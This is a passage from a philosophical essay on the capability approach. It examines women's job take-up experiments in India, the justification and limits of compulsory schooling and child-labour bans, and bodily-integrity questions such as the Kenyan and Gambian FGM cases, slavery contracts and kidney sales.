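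In a harder case, an employer starts hiring women on good terms, but most don't apply because they long ago accepted that paid work is for men. Under the rule, this still counts as a gap in capability. Whether that is an error depends on how far obstacles in a person's own mind count as limits on capability. Sen counts internal limitations as well as external ones, so he could agree that some of these women are not yet able to take the job. More vacancies would do little for them, but a trial week or meeting women who already work there might help more.

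### Options that are open on paper

An option may be legal and still impose a burden that most people would not accept. Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* describes a patriarchal community whose men aggressively remind women that their place is indoors. The nearest city has jobs for women, and these women are fit enough to work and could commute there, as women from more liberal communities already do. But a woman from the patriarchal community needs far more courage to do so, and if the burden is excessive, Robeyns says, her capability to work in the city is "virtually nonexistent".

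The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose analysis Robeyns draws on, distinguishes several kinds of burden. An option may be difficult to take up, other people may penalise a person for taking it, or she may believe it is closed to her. An assessor would look for different evidence of each: the length and cost of the journey to work, what happened to women who took jobs, and what a woman expects her neighbours to do if she takes one. Those expectations can be wrong. In a Saudi experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, correcting men's beliefs about what other men thought of women working outside the home raised sign-ups for a job service by 9 percentage points, or 36 percent.

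Low odds of success, which Robeyns calls a lack of robustness, can also make a person appear to decline an option she wants. For example, someone with a psychiatric condition may have some chance of finding work, but a much smaller chance than she would have without the condition.

Suppose a job is worth 1,000 rupees to each of two people, and applying costs each of them 150 rupees in fares and lost time. A man with a 50 percent chance of getting it can expect 500 rupees on average, so he applies. A woman with a 10 percent chance can expect only 100, less than the cost of applying, so she doesn't. An official who saw only the list of applicants might think she wanted the job less than he did. No particular probability separates having an option from lacking one, so it is better to report the probability than to answer yes or no.

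People may also refuse an option because it lacks the security that Wolff and de-Shalit emphasise and that Nussbaum calls "capability security". A woman might turn down a job that could end next month if taking it meant a lasting quarrel with her mother-in-law, although she would accept it on a permanent contract.

### An experiment on home-based work

Researchers can learn more about refusals by changing one feature of an option at a time. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) did this with women from 1,670 households in and around Kolkata, India. All the women were outside the labour force, could read Hindi or Bangla, and had access to a smartphone. Recruiters did not mention a job, to avoid attracting only women who were looking for one. Sixty-nine percent of the women had never worked for pay, and only 36 percent said they would have the final say on whether to take a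 job.

The researchers randomly assigned each household to a control group, which got no offer, or to one of five versions of a part-time job. The women would record speech on their phones for a month, to help train voice software, and could earn up to 4,000 rupees (about 50 dollars). Four versions were done at home. They differed in whether a woman could have her children beside her, and in whether she chose her hours freely each day or kept to a three-hour slot she had picked in advance. In the fifth version, women worked in an office a short ride away, which had an all-female staff but did not allow children. The table shows how many women started work, meaning they completed at least one task.

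| Terms of the job | Started work |
|---|---|
| At the office, without children | 15% |
| At home, fixed hours, children not alongside | 29% |
| At home, free hours, children not alongside | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children alongside | 46% |
| At home, free hours, children alongside | 48% |

Moving the job into the home doubled take-up, and letting women mind their children while they worked raised it by a further 50% or more. Flexible hours made no significant difference, so lack of time does not seem to have kept these women out of part-time work.

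Because Ho and colleagues made the offers at random, the women offered office work had, on average, the same preferences as those offered work at home. The difference between 15 and 48 percent must therefore come from the terms of the job. Robeyns's rule, by contrast, relies on the assumption that men and women have the same preferences on average.

Flexibility raised take-up one and a half times as much among women whose attitudes to gender roles were more traditional than the median as among other women. An analyst with only an attitude survey might have concluded that these more traditional women were out of paid work by preference, yet many of them took a job once it no longer conflicted with what they or their families considered proper.

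Two to three months later, the researchers made every woman a second random offer. In the control group, 19 percent of women started an office job. The share was 8 percentage points higher among women whose first offer was for more flexible work. Women with traditional views also became slightly less traditional after a job offer, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This change in attitudes may explain the higher take-up, but Ho and colleagues point out that the women may also have learned to trust the employer.

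A trial with rural women found a smaller effect. G²LM|LIC's *Connecting Rural Women to Global Value Chains via Home-Based Work* (2025) reports that offering jobs at home instead of in a workshop raised take-up by about 26 percent. That figure covers only women who had completed training, and many of the women most constrained by their families may never have done so.

### A worked example with 100 women

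Of 100 women like those in West Bengal, none of whom has a paid job, about 15 would start the office job if it were the only offer, and about 48 would start the most flexible home job if offered that instead. Ho and colleagues found that women who would accept office work would almost always accept the flexible job too, so nearly all of the 15 are among the 48. About 33 women would therefore work on the flexible terms but not at the office, and about 52 would take neither job.

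The 15 could have worked all along if someone had offered them a job. The acceptances among the 33 show that they did not generally prefer to go without paid work. They do not prove that the office job was beyond these women's reach, since one woman's husband may have forbidden it while another merely disliked the journey. Evidence from Mumbai suggests that inconvenience is not the main explanation. In a separate experiment there, Jalota and Ho raised the monthly wage on offer from 5,000 to 24,000 rupees, and take-up rose by only 7 percentage points. If inconvenience were the main obstacle, the higher wage should have persuaded more women.

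Starting work does not prove that a woman was free to refuse it, either. Most of the women in the study did not have the final say, and a husband who can keep his wife at home may also be able to send her out to earn. Her acceptance shows that she can do paid work, but to find out whether she could have declined it, an assessor has to ask her in private.

The 52 who refused are the hardest to classify. Some may be content at home, and others may think a month's work is not worth a family argument. Lowe and McKelway (2024) suggest that Indian husbands may withhold information about jobs to keep their wives from working, and that some couples may never discuss an offer because bargaining over it is too burdensome. Without further investigation, the number of women with a real option of paid work once the flexible job is available could be anything from 48, if every refusal was forced, to 100,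 if every refusal was free.

Interviews can narrow the range. Suppose that 18 of the 52 say their families would not allow the job, 9 are too ill to do it, and 25 say they would rather not. If the answers are honest, 27 women still lack the option, and the number who have it is between 48 and 73, depending on how many of the 25 could take the job. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints*, warn that women who have never had a job may be mistaken about what they want from one and what prevents them from working. If a woman tried the work and then refused it, that would be better evidence that she was declining the option. Until then, an assessor should report the range of 48 to 73 and keep the offer open to all 25.

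## Children and compulsory schooling

Most governments require young children to attend school, and Sen and Nussbaum both accept this. They think a government may require certain outcomes of children, even though it should usually leave adults free to make choices such as turning down a job. Their reasons differ, which affects how long compulsion can last and what it can include.

### Sen's argument from later freedom

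Saito (2003), in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education*, draws on an interview in which Sen considers a child who does not want a vaccination. Sen supports vaccinating the child anyway because of the freedom the child will have in later life. An adult who considers only what the child wants today leaves out most of the freedom at stake.

The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let b₁ be what a child does now, chosen from her present capability set Q₁, and let Q₂ be the capability set she will have as an adult. Then

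Q₂ = g(b₁, z)

where z stands for her later resources and surroundings, and g describes how her childhood and those conditions together produce her adult options. Compulsory vaccination takes one option out of Q₁, that of staying unvaccinated. In return it keeps in Q₂ all the lives that the disease would have ruled out. The government is still aiming at capability, but over a whole life.

Vaccination is an easy case because the child gives up little, but school takes far more of her time. At five hours a day and 200 days a year, eight years of school take 8,000 hours that she might have spent playing, earning money or learning her parents' trade. Someone who accepts Sen's argument for vaccination still needs to know that school adds enough to Q₂ to be worth those hours.

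The argument also seems to justify too much interference with adults. An adult who gives up smoking will probably have more freedom later too, but Sen doesn't conclude that the government should make her stop. He needs a reason to treat the child's present choice differently, and he offers one in a New Delhi lecture, *Children and Human Rights* (Sen, 2006). Sen distinguishes the process aspect of freedom, making one's own choices, from the opportunity aspect, what one is able to achieve. An airline passenger wants the freedom to fly safely, but she would not get more of it by taking the controls. Similarly, people's freedom from malaria depends largely on public health policy. Sen thinks the process aspect matters little for children, apart from such things as the freedom to get attention by screaming. He thinks the opportunity aspect matters a great deal, and he includes both the opportunities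 children have now and those they will have later.

The comparison with the passenger is imperfect, because she chose to board the plane and a child did not choose her parents or government. Sen also measures a child's opportunities by what she "can be reasonably expected to want", which leaves adults to decide what that is. An official who used the same test on adults would come close to the coercion Isaiah Berlin feared. The argument therefore works only if children can't yet judge well for themselves, which becomes less true as they grow older.

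Compulsion also addresses only refusal, so a law that requires vaccination does not help a child whose village has no vaccine. When Sen gave the lecture, more than 40 percent of Indian children were partly or wholly unprotected from avoidable diseases. He attributed this to failures by governments, families and other members of society, not to refusal by the children.

### Nussbaum's two grounds

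Nussbaum has defended compulsory education, compulsory health care and an age of consent for sex. In a 2006 passage that Schweiger and Graf (2015) quote in *Social Justice for Children*, she gives two grounds for requiring functionings of children, namely their "cognitive immaturity" and their need to do certain things to have the corresponding capabilities as adults.

The second ground rests on Nussbaum's view that people build internal capabilities by using them. A girl cannot learn to read just by having the option of reading. If she declines that option throughout her childhood, she will not have it in the same form at twenty, because she will be unable to read the books available to her.

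The two grounds for compulsion, building adult capabilities and children's immature judgment, usually support the same policy, but either can apply without the other. Suppose a child with a fatal illness refuses a medicine that would ease her pain. The medicine will not give her any adult capabilities, but her parents may still insist on it because she is too young to weigh a bitter taste against a night of pain. A woman of thirty who has never learned to read needs practice as much as a seven-year-old does, but she can decide whether learning is worth the effort.

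If the need for practice were enough to justify compulsion, the government could force an adult who cannot read to attend a literacy class. Nussbaum's general preference for capabilities rules that out, so requiring adults to practise would need some further defence. A young child's immaturity explains why her refusal does not settle the matter, and her need for practice explains why the government should insist on school in particular. By adolescence, the need for practice may again be the only ground, because a sixteen-year-old who wants to leave school may understand the decision quite well and still have a lot to learn.

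### Whether justice owes children the outcome itself

Both of these arguments treat childhood largely as preparation. Schweiger and Graf think this misses part of what justice owes children. In their view, children are entitled to important functionings themselves, up to a threshold, and a child who falls below it suffers an injustice. They think capabilities become more important as the child grows up. For adults, capabilities matter most, and the government should stop imposing functionings on people who don't want them.

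Schweiger and Graf want policy to protect both a child's "well-being", meaning how her life goes now, and her "well-becoming", meaning how it will go later. Suppose an eight-year-old goes hungry for a year and then recovers completely. Her adult capability set is the same as if she had never gone hungry, so if only later freedom mattered, nothing would have been wrong. Schweiger and Graf would say she had a claim to be well nourished at eight.

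Schweiger and Graf also doubt that options are worth much to very young children. Offering a toddler many potentially valuable options does not make her freer in any way she can appreciate, and having to decide may burden her. They are responding partly to the philosopher Colin Macleod, who argues that the idea of a capability assumes someone able to make autonomous decisions and therefore fits young children badly. They accept his point about young children but keep the framework by putting functionings first.

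Hart and Brando (2018), in *A capability approach to children's well-being, agency and participatory rights in education*, distinguish between a school canteen that provides healthy food and one that makes sure pupils eat it. If five-year-olds throw the vegetables away, the first canteen has failed by Schweiger and Graf's standard, because with small children the functioning is the target. This makes an assessor's work simpler, since she can weigh the children and count who comes to school.

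The view still needs a way to decide which functionings to insist on, since few people want the government to supervise every part of childhood. Schweiger and Graf borrow two ideas from Wolff and de-Shalit. A "fertile functioning" improves other parts of a person's life, as good health helps a child to learn and make friends. A "corrosive disadvantage" causes further disadvantages, as abuse in childhood can lead to psychiatric illness and poverty. A functioning can be useful without its absence being corrosive. A sense of humour, for example, helps people cope with many situations, but those who lack one mostly manage. The strongest candidates for compulsion are functionings whose absence does lasting damage, and empirical research is needed to identify them.

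An argument that some people are unable to choose for themselves can be extended to others. Men have often described women as dependent and less competent in order to keep them powerless. Schweiger and Graf reply that such descriptions are false of women, whereas young children really are less able to judge and easier to harm. The exception for children therefore can't rest on dependence alone, because a wife who relies on her husband's income is also dependent, yet she needs a better fallback position rather than someone to choose for her.

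### Parents and the right to an open future

Compulsory schooling restricts parents as well as children. A father who wants his daughter to work on the farm has to let her go to school, and parents who distrust what schools teach may have to send their children anyway. Dixon and Nussbaum (2012), in *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach*, accept limits on parents' freedom when those limits are needed to protect children's future capabilities.

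The philosopher Joel Feinberg called the interest at stake "a child's right to an open future". A child can't yet use some of the rights she will have as an adult, such as the right to choose an occupation, but adults can violate them in advance. If her parents keep her from learning anything except farm work, she will reach adulthood with a legal right to choose other jobs but without the skills to do them.

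Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, tests the idea on the American case of *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The court ruled that parents from the Amish, a Christian community that keeps apart from modern life, could take their children out of school after the eighth grade and train them in the community's own vocational and farming schools. In Bandman's account, the ruling denied a fifteen-year-old called Barbara the right to decide on her own education.

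That complaint differs from Feinberg's. With a right to decide, Barbara could have chosen to leave school and farm, whereas a right to an open future might have required the state to keep her in school against her wishes and her parents'. Anyone who defends both rights has to say which takes priority for a fifteen-year-old.

An open future can at most mean that adults keep a good range of lives within a child's reach, because no upbringing keeps every option open. Years in a town high school may make it harder for a girl to settle into Amish life, just as years on a farm make it harder for her to become a doctor. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up other things she could have learned. Basic schooling does well by this standard because reading and arithmetic are useful in many occupations, including farming. The case for two more years of a general curriculum at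 fourteen is weaker, particularly if the alternative is serious training.

One could ask instead what the child will think when she grows up. Schweiger and Graf expect that people allowed to quit school at seven would later blame their parents and government. They are probably right about seven-year-olds, but upbringing also shapes the adult's judgement. A woman who left school at fourteen and has lived contentedly among the Amish may thank her parents, and a woman who went to university may thank the state. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, so neither woman's gratitude shows that she had the better upbringing.

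### Parents who do not value autonomy

Some parents object to the purpose of schooling as well as its length. They believe a good life consists in obeying God or deferring to one's elders, and they don't want teachers encouraging their children to question this. Nussbaum has to take the objection seriously because she wants citizens with different religions to be able to accept her principles. She rejects the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that the state should promote autonomy as part of the good life, because she thinks doing so would demean citizens who disagree.

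In *Educating for Autonomy*, Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014) agree that the state should not rank autonomous lives above obedient ones, but they think Nussbaum's position leaves her with too little to teach. Raz gives three conditions for autonomy: freedom from coercion, an adequate set of options and the mental capacity to choose among them. As they read Nussbaum, her "political" autonomy includes the first two but not the third. That would be a serious gap, because a girl who has learned that certain choices are not for her may never consider them. A school that tells her about careers in engineering gives her information, but Ferracioli and Terlazzo argue that it does not expand what she is actually able to do if she doesn't see herself as entitled to choose one.

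They therefore want public schools to develop a critical and emotional capacity for choice, including choices that conflict with the norms of a child's family. Saito also sees a role for education in developing both people's capacities and their judgement about how to use them.

To reconcile this with respect for parents, Ferracioli and Terlazzo separate two ideas that they think Nussbaum conflates. A principle is comprehensive if it applies outside politics, for example to marriage and religion. It is perfectionist only if it also makes a claim about the ultimate human good. They propose a conception of autonomy that is comprehensive but not perfectionist. The state would value autonomy as a means, on the grounds that everybody has an interest in being able to find meaning in life and that questions about how to live are hard enough that thoughtful people disagree. Schools would teach autonomy,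 so parents would not have to teach a value they reject.

The proposal answers the charge that the state is declaring some citizens' way of life inferior, but it will not satisfy every parent. A father who is certain that meaning comes from obedience will deny that his daughter needs to be able to question it, and he may see little difference between a school that calls autonomy good and one that calls it useful. He may also be right that fewer children will keep the faith if they learn to question it.

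A state can't be neutral between a religious father and his daughter, because leaving her schooling to him also settles something about her life. It has to weigh his wish to pass on his beliefs against her ability to hold them, or give them up, for her own reasons. The school can reduce the conflict by teaching her to make choices without requiring any particular one, so it has done its job if she examines her father's religion at sixteen and keeps it.

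### Where compulsion should stop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child treats everyone under eighteen as a child. This puts toddlers and seventeen-year-olds in one category. Schweiger and Graf point out that a typical two-year-old differs more in skills and capacities from a twelve-year-old than a typical 25-year-old does from a 55-year-old. They add that treating an adolescent like a toddler is humiliating, and that it is unclear whether some older children are worse at making choices than many adults.

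Hart and Brando compare a three-year-old and a teenager who both want to wear summer clothes in the snow. Most people would overrule the three-year-old but might let the teenager get cold. Hart and Brando also repeat another writer's examples of a sixteen-year-old glider pilot and a twelve-year-old who swam the English Channel. These examples show that adults can underestimate children, but they are exceptional. Swimming the Channel also takes strength and determination, which are different from the judgement needed to decide whether to leave school.

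Dixon and Nussbaum would give children as much freedom to decide as their "actual—or potential" capacity for reasoned choice allows. For adolescents this may include decisions about sex and reproduction, religion and which parent to live with. The word "potential" makes the principle hard to apply, since nearly every toddler has the potential for reasoned choice. More practically, they follow the legal scholar Emily Buss in suggesting that children need practice, so young people should make some decisions before they are fully ready, within limits that keep mistakes from doing too much harm.

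Nussbaum's second ground is also a reason against compulsion that leaves pupils no choices. If people acquire abilities by using them, a pupil who never chooses anything before she turns eighteen will be bad at choosing. A school could require a fourteen-year-old to attend but let her pick some of her subjects. It could stock the canteen with healthy food and let her decide what to eat, although it might supervise a five-year-old's lunch.

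Whether a child should be allowed to leave school depends partly on how easily she could return. Suppose a sixteen-year-old leaves to work in a garage. If she can come back at twenty without paying fees, she keeps the option of finishing her education, and there is a good case for letting her go. If colleges refuse older students, or if she leaves instead to marry into a family that will never let her return, she may lose that option for good. A government can therefore make an earlier leaving age safer by offering free education to adults.

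Some adolescents give up school for other people. Hart and Brando report that 48.3 million children in sub-Saharan Africa had been orphaned by the end of 2005, about a third of them because of AIDS, and that such children often interrupt their education to work or care for others. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which includes pursuing goals that don't benefit her. A fourteen-year-old who leaves school to feed her brothers may fully understand what she is giving up. Overruling her would protect her education but harm her brothers, while deferring to her would accept a choice that no fourteen-year-old should face. It would be better to get food and care to the household so that she can go back to school.

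Any law has to set a school leaving age, which will be too high for some young people and too low for others. The arguments support strict compulsion through the years when children learn to read, write and calculate. After that, the government should need stronger evidence for each extra year, because the pupil's judgement is improving and another year of lessons may add less than earlier ones did.

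### Testing whether compulsion widens later freedom

Philosophy alone can't settle whether the 8,000 hours are worth it. Comparing adults who stayed in school with adults who left early doesn't settle it either, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Girls who stay may have richer parents or live closer to a town, and either could explain why they later have better jobs.

A change in the law, such as Turkey's 1997 extension of compulsory schooling from five years to eight, allows a fairer comparison. Children just young enough for the new rule to cover them should otherwise resemble those just too old for it. If the younger group marry later or get different jobs, and there was no similar sudden change between earlier age groups, the law is a likely cause.

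The calculation has to allow for the girls whose schooling the law didn't affect. Suppose, with invented figures for an imaginary country, that a reform raises the share of girls who complete eight years of school from 60 to 80 percent, and that the share who marry before eighteen falls from 25 to 21 percent. Only 20 girls in every 100 got more schooling because of the law. If it changed marriage only through their schooling, the effect on those girls is

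(25 − 21) / (80 − 60) = 0.2

or a fall of 20 percentage points in their chance of marrying before eighteen. The condition matters. If the government built roads or opened clinics for the same age group at the same time, some of the fall might be due to those.

Even a clear result would need interpreting, because schooling, marriage and work are all functionings. A law that keeps girls in class until fourteen will probably reduce marriage at thirteen just by keeping them busy. A lower marriage rate at seventeen, when school is no longer compulsory, is better evidence that the girls gained some power to refuse. To find out whether they did, a researcher would also have to ask who chose the husband and what would have happened if the girl had said no.

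A fall in work among twelve-year-olds mostly shows that the law was enforced, so work in adulthood is more informative. If more of the women covered by the reform have jobs at thirty, they must have been able to get them. If the number doesn't change, the schooling may have been poor, the women may prefer to be at home, or employers may not hire women. In the last case, the reform built an internal capability without the conditions for using it, and another year of compulsory schooling would not help.

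### Compulsion without provision

Dixon and Nussbaum note that India's 1950 constitution directs the state to provide for a right to education "within the limits of its economic capacity". The later Right to Education Act makes elementary schooling free and compulsory, and requires governments both to provide places and to ensure that children attend. On the capability approach, the duty to provide places should come first, because punishing parents for a child's absence adds nothing to her options if the nearest school is out of reach or the teacher rarely comes.

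Even when school is free, a family loses what the child could have earned by working. A ban on child labour is meant to address this, and Schweiger and Graf think there are very good reasons for one. But a ban removes the family's worst option without necessarily giving it a better one.

Suppose a family needs 300 rupees a day for food and rent, and the parents earn 240. Their son earns the other 60 by working three hours at 20 rupees an hour. The government bans child labour but rarely inspects. Employers who still hire children now risk a fine, so they offer 15 rupees an hour. The boy has to work four hours to earn the same 60 rupees, which leaves him less time for school. If the government enforced the ban fully, he would stop working, but the family would be 60 rupees short.

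But if employers replaced children with adults and the parents' earnings rose to 300 rupees, the boy could stop working and the family would still eat. The outcome depends on enforcement, how easily adults can do the children's jobs and how close families are to the minimum they need.

Some children can attend school only because they work. *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities* (Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with 104 delegates to a children's congress on child labour, held in Florence in May 2004. The congress brought together children aged 11 to 17, and most delegates were former child labourers. Some were still working to pay their school fees. An effective ban on child labour, on its own, would have ended their schooling as well as their work.

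The delegates ranked education, love and care as the most important capabilities for children. This is some evidence that young people who have done such work value what compulsory schooling is supposed to secure. It is weak evidence about working children in general, because many delegates had already benefited from education or training and had joined a campaign against child labour. Biggeri and colleagues acknowledge that the delegates did not represent all the world's children.

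They also warn that the usual definitions of child labour pay too little attention to household chores. A ban on employment might move a girl from a workshop to her home, where she cooks and looks after the baby while her mother goes out to work. The employment figures would improve, but she would still be missing school. To give her a real chance to attend, a government would have to make up for what her family loses when she goes to school, through childcare, better wages for her parents or payments conditional on attendance.

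## Bodily integrity

Laws against assault seem to be an exception to the rule that governments should secure options for adults and leave the outcomes to them, because the police can arrest an attacker without asking whether the victim wants protection. But a government can intervene in what happens to a person's body in three different ways. It can stop other people from attacking her, forbid an irreversible procedure she has agreed to, or impose medical treatment she refuses.

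### Assault, bans and forced treatment

A law against assault gives a woman control over what other people do to her body and lets her decide how to use that control. She can take up boxing, have an operation or sleep with someone, any of which could be a crime without her consent. Nussbaum mentions a wife's right to refuse sex with her husband, which for many centuries people did not understand as a matter of bodily integrity. A wife who gains that right can still choose to have sex with him. The law secures a capability without requiring any functioning of her, so it is not an exception to the focus on capabilities.

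Banning something that a competent woman of thirty has agreed to removes an option she has now in order to preserve others for later. Compulsory childhood vaccination does the same, but its defence rests on the child's immaturity. That defence doesn't apply to her, so the ban needs another.

Suppose a man with gangrene in his foot refuses an amputation, although he understands that he will probably die without it. If the only aim were to preserve his future options, surgeons should operate, since he would have more options alive with one foot than dead. Yet holding him down to remove his foot would be the kind of violence that bodily integrity is supposed to rule out. The value that justifies laws against assault therefore also limits what a government may do to people for their own good. It also limits how a government may enforce bans. Making women undergo genital examinations to find out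 whether they had had an illegal procedure would violate the bodily integrity that the ban was meant to protect.

Someone could consistently accept bans on some operations while rejecting all forced operations, because a ban stops the surgeon and leaves the patient's body alone. But Nussbaum's definition of bodily integrity includes choice in matters of reproduction, so a ban on voluntary sterilisation would still harm a woman by taking away part of this capability, even though no one touched her body.

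### Celibacy and genital cutting

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum contrasts celibacy with genital cutting. A woman with normal opportunities for sexual satisfaction can choose celibacy, just as someone with plenty of food can choose to fast, and Nussbaum does not object to that choice. Genital cutting takes away the opportunity for sexual satisfaction and, Nussbaum adds, the chance to choose celibacy, because a woman cannot give up satisfaction that was never available to her.

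Female genital mutilation (FGM) is the usual legal name for removing or injuring the external genitals of a woman or girl for non-medical reasons. The World Health Organization distinguishes four types. Type I removes part or all of the clitoris, Type II also removes the inner labia, and Type III narrows the vaginal opening, often with stitches. Type IV covers all other forms, such as pricking, piercing and burning.

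Doctors who testified in the High Court of Kenya's *Kamau v Attorney General & 2 others* (2021) described the sexual effects of cutting differently. Guyo Jaldesa, an obstetrician, said that removing the clitoris reduces sexual feeling, which would still leave some opportunity for sexual satisfaction. Joachim Osur, a sexual health specialist, spoke of women who lose all desire, cannot have an orgasm and never have satisfying sex. A prick with a needle is unlikely to have either effect. The contrast with celibacy therefore fits the severe types of cutting best.

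The case against cutting rests on more than the loss of sexual satisfaction. The court also heard evidence of bleeding, infection, incontinence, obstructed labour and death. An asexual woman whose family had her cut as a child has as strong a complaint as anyone else, even though she had no sexual satisfaction to lose. Begon's proposal that governments should secure people's control over their sexual expression explains her complaint better than Nussbaum's wording does.

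When applied to girls, the ban is a law against assault. Human Rights Watch's *Gambia's Supreme Court to Decide on FGM Ban* (2026) describes how adults often hold girls down by force. Cutting a girl also permanently removes a choice she could otherwise make as an adult, if the law allowed it. One can therefore support a ban on cutting children without taking a view on what adults may do.

### Adult consent in Kenya

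Tatu Kamau, a Kenyan public health doctor, went to court in 2017 over the second of these questions. Kenya's Prohibition of Female Genital Mutilation Act of 2011 punishes anyone who performs the procedure, even if the person undergoing it consents. The Star's *No consent to harm yourself* (2021) points out that Kamau did not challenge the laws that protect children. She wanted willing adults to be able to have a trained doctor perform the procedure.

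Kamau argued that the Act tied the rights of grown women to those of girls. She cited a South African ruling that the ability to run one's own affairs, "even to one's own detriment", is the essence of freedom and a vital part of dignity. She asked why the state tolerated alcohol and smoking, and why trained practitioners could circumcise men while women had to go to untrained cutters who worked secretly in dirty conditions. The Standard's *Court calls for legislation to outlaw type four FGM* quotes her saying that doctors already operate on women's genitals "for cosmetic reasons".

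Three judges dismissed the petition on 17 March 2021. They accepted that the Act limits rights to culture and religion, but Kenya's constitution allows reasonable and proportionate limits, and they thought the medical evidence of harm was enough to justify these. They also rejected the comparison with men, because experts had testified that male circumcision has health benefits, such as a lower risk of HIV transmission.

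That argument from harm is respectable, though people can disagree about how much harm an adult may accept. Two of the judges' other arguments are weaker. They said that nobody can license another person to commit a crime, which is true, but Kamau was asking whether cutting a willing adult should be a crime at all. They also said that the constitution contains no freedom to harm oneself. "We are not persuaded that one can choose to undergo a harmful practice," they wrote, pointing to the offence of attempted suicide. As a general principle, this would forbid far too much, including the smoking that Kamau had mentioned.

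The judges also doubted that adult women consent freely, and testimony supported this doubt. One witness had run away from home at twelve to avoid cutting, and her family beat her when she came back. Although she later earned a university degree, her community still treated her as a child in its cultural life, and she eventually moved to Nairobi. Another witness told her parents that she did not want the procedure. Her mother replied that nobody would marry her, and her father took her and her ten-year-old sister to a doctor who cut them both. Other evidence concerned women who marry into a community that practises cutting and have to undergo it at their wedding or during labour.

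This shows that girls could not refuse and that a woman who escapes may still suffer consequences for it as an adult. It shows much less about someone like Kamau, who knows the medical risks and defends the practice anyway. All the survivors whose ages the judgment gives were seventeen or younger when they were cut. The judges nevertheless concluded that social pressure makes women "as vulnerable as children". The court could have reached the same result without that comparison.

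Suppose 100 women in a community that practises cutting reach adulthood uncut, and their relatives press all of them to undergo the procedure. Ten want it, 60 don't but would give in, and 30 would refuse however hard they were pressed. If the law accepts consent as a defence, 70 undergo the procedure, 60 of them against their own wishes. A fully enforced ban stops the ten who want it and protects the 60, who can tell their relatives that they are asking someone to commit a crime. If 60 wanted it and only ten would give in, the ban would override many more choices than it protected. A government that defends a ban by pointing to social pressure therefore needs some idea of how many women are really in each group.

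Kamau's proposal of a trained doctor would not help the 60. A doctor might make the procedure safer, but the judges held that this does not mitigate the harm. They relied on the woman whose father had taken her to a doctor, who had suffered incontinence, nightmares and a difficult labour like the others. Her case shows that a doctor's involvement doesn't prevent lasting injury, though one case can't show that a hospital is no safer than a razor blade at home, particularly where infection is concerned.

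The judges agreed with Kamau on one point, that the Act left out some practices of a small minority, including labiaplasty, a cosmetic operation on the labia, for women who can afford it. They called this "not an idle point". Parliament could remove the inconsistency by letting adults choose both kinds of procedure or by banning both. The court ordered the Attorney General to send the National Assembly proposals for prohibiting all harmful forms. A defender of labiaplasty could answer that patients face less pressure from their families and less risk to their health. That may well be right, but the argument depends on severity and consent, so it would also support Kamau if she could show that some women freely choose a mild form of cutting.

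After the ruling, Kamau complained that the rights of women "have been subsumed in those of a child", according to iNFOnews' *Kenyan court refuses to allow female genital mutiliation*, and her representative said she would appeal.

### The attempt to repeal the Gambian ban

The Gambia banned genital cutting in 2015 but hardly enforced the law. Somji (2025), in *Navigating the politics of backlash*, traces the campaign for repeal to the first convictions, in 2023. In March 2024, 42 members of the National Assembly voted to advance a bill that would have lifted the ban. The Assembly rejected the bill in July by 34 votes to 19. Touray (2026), in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, credits months of organising by women's groups for the bill's defeat.

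Almameh Gibba, who had introduced the bill, then went to the Supreme Court with seven other plaintiffs. They argue that cutting is a deeply rooted cultural and religious practice. The state's lawyer, Adama Okete, replied that nobody asks the victims for their consent, according to EWN's *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban* (2025). The court heard expert evidence in July 2026 and adjourned to 14 July, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reported that the challenge was still before the court in early August, and its *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026) described the practice as still illegal later that month.

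Supporters of repeal also speak of choice, but in a different sense from Kamau. The Point's *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026) explains that they want families to be free to decide for their daughters, and that most people cut in the country are children. A one-month-old girl bled to death after the procedure in August 2025. Letting her parents decide gave her no option, so even if Kamau is right about an adult's right to consent, that right does not support the Gambian plaintiffs' case.

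Atlantic Fellows' *Law, culture and social change* mentions that the court could also narrow the ban to allow medicalised forms of cutting. This would change who cuts an infant, but she still could not consent. A rule that allowed the procedure only for adults would be much easier to defend.

### Slavery contracts and organ sales

Nussbaum thinks virtually everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery, even if a majority favoured it and the slave had agreed to a contract. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a man who sells himself uses his freedom once to give up every later use of it.

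A slavery contract is easier to deal with than an operation because only the law makes the contract irreversible. Courts can let a woman work for a master without pay, as long as they refuse to send her back when she leaves. She loses the power to bind her later self but keeps every other option, including staying.

Refusing to enforce slavery contracts can still do harm. A father might want to sell himself to pay for his daughter's medical treatment, but no buyer would pay much for a slave who was free to leave. If the government refuses to enforce the contract and does nothing else, the daughter goes untreated, much as a ban on child labour can leave a poor family short of food. The father's situation is a much better reason to treat the girl for free than to enforce the contract, which would take away almost all his options in exchange for one thing that the state could provide.

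Nussbaum thinks supporters of the capabilities approach can reasonably disagree about organ sales, hard drugs and dangerous sports. Unless removing an option would make a life incompatible with human dignity, she thinks the approach often gives little guidance, and she is content to leave the decision to ordinary politics.

Someone who sells a kidney undergoes the same operation and the same irreversible loss as someone who gives one to a sister. Anyone who would ban the sale but allow the gift therefore has to object to the payment, or to the situation of the people who accept it, rather than to the loss of the kidney.

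Suppose a poor farmer owes 200,000 rupees, and a broker offers him that much for a kidney. He understands the risks and would rather lose the kidney than his land. A ban on kidney sales would leave him with both kidneys and the debt, which does not seem to respect his judgement.

But a legal option to sell a kidney may hurt farmers who would never choose to sell one. If moneylenders know that a kidney fetches 200,000 rupees, they may lend against it and demand the sale when a borrower cannot repay. In Sen's model of the household, a wife could gain from a job she never took because it improved her fallback position. A legal kidney market could instead weaken a borrower's position by giving the lender a new threat. How often this would happen and whether sellers get out of debt are empirical questions, which is probably why Nussbaum leaves the case of kidney sales open but not that of slavery.

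### Choices that close options for good

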